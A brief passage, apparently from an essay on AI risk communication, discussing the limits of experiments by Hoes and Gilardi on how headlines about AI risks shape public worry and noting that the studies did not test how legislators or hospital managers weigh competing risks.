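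The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi measured people's worries shortly after they read a few headlines. Years of dramatic warnings might have a different effect. People can easily worry about two risks at once, but a parliament has limited time to debate AI, and a hospital can't spend the same £1 million on both risks. The experiments did not test how legislators or hospital managers make those choices.
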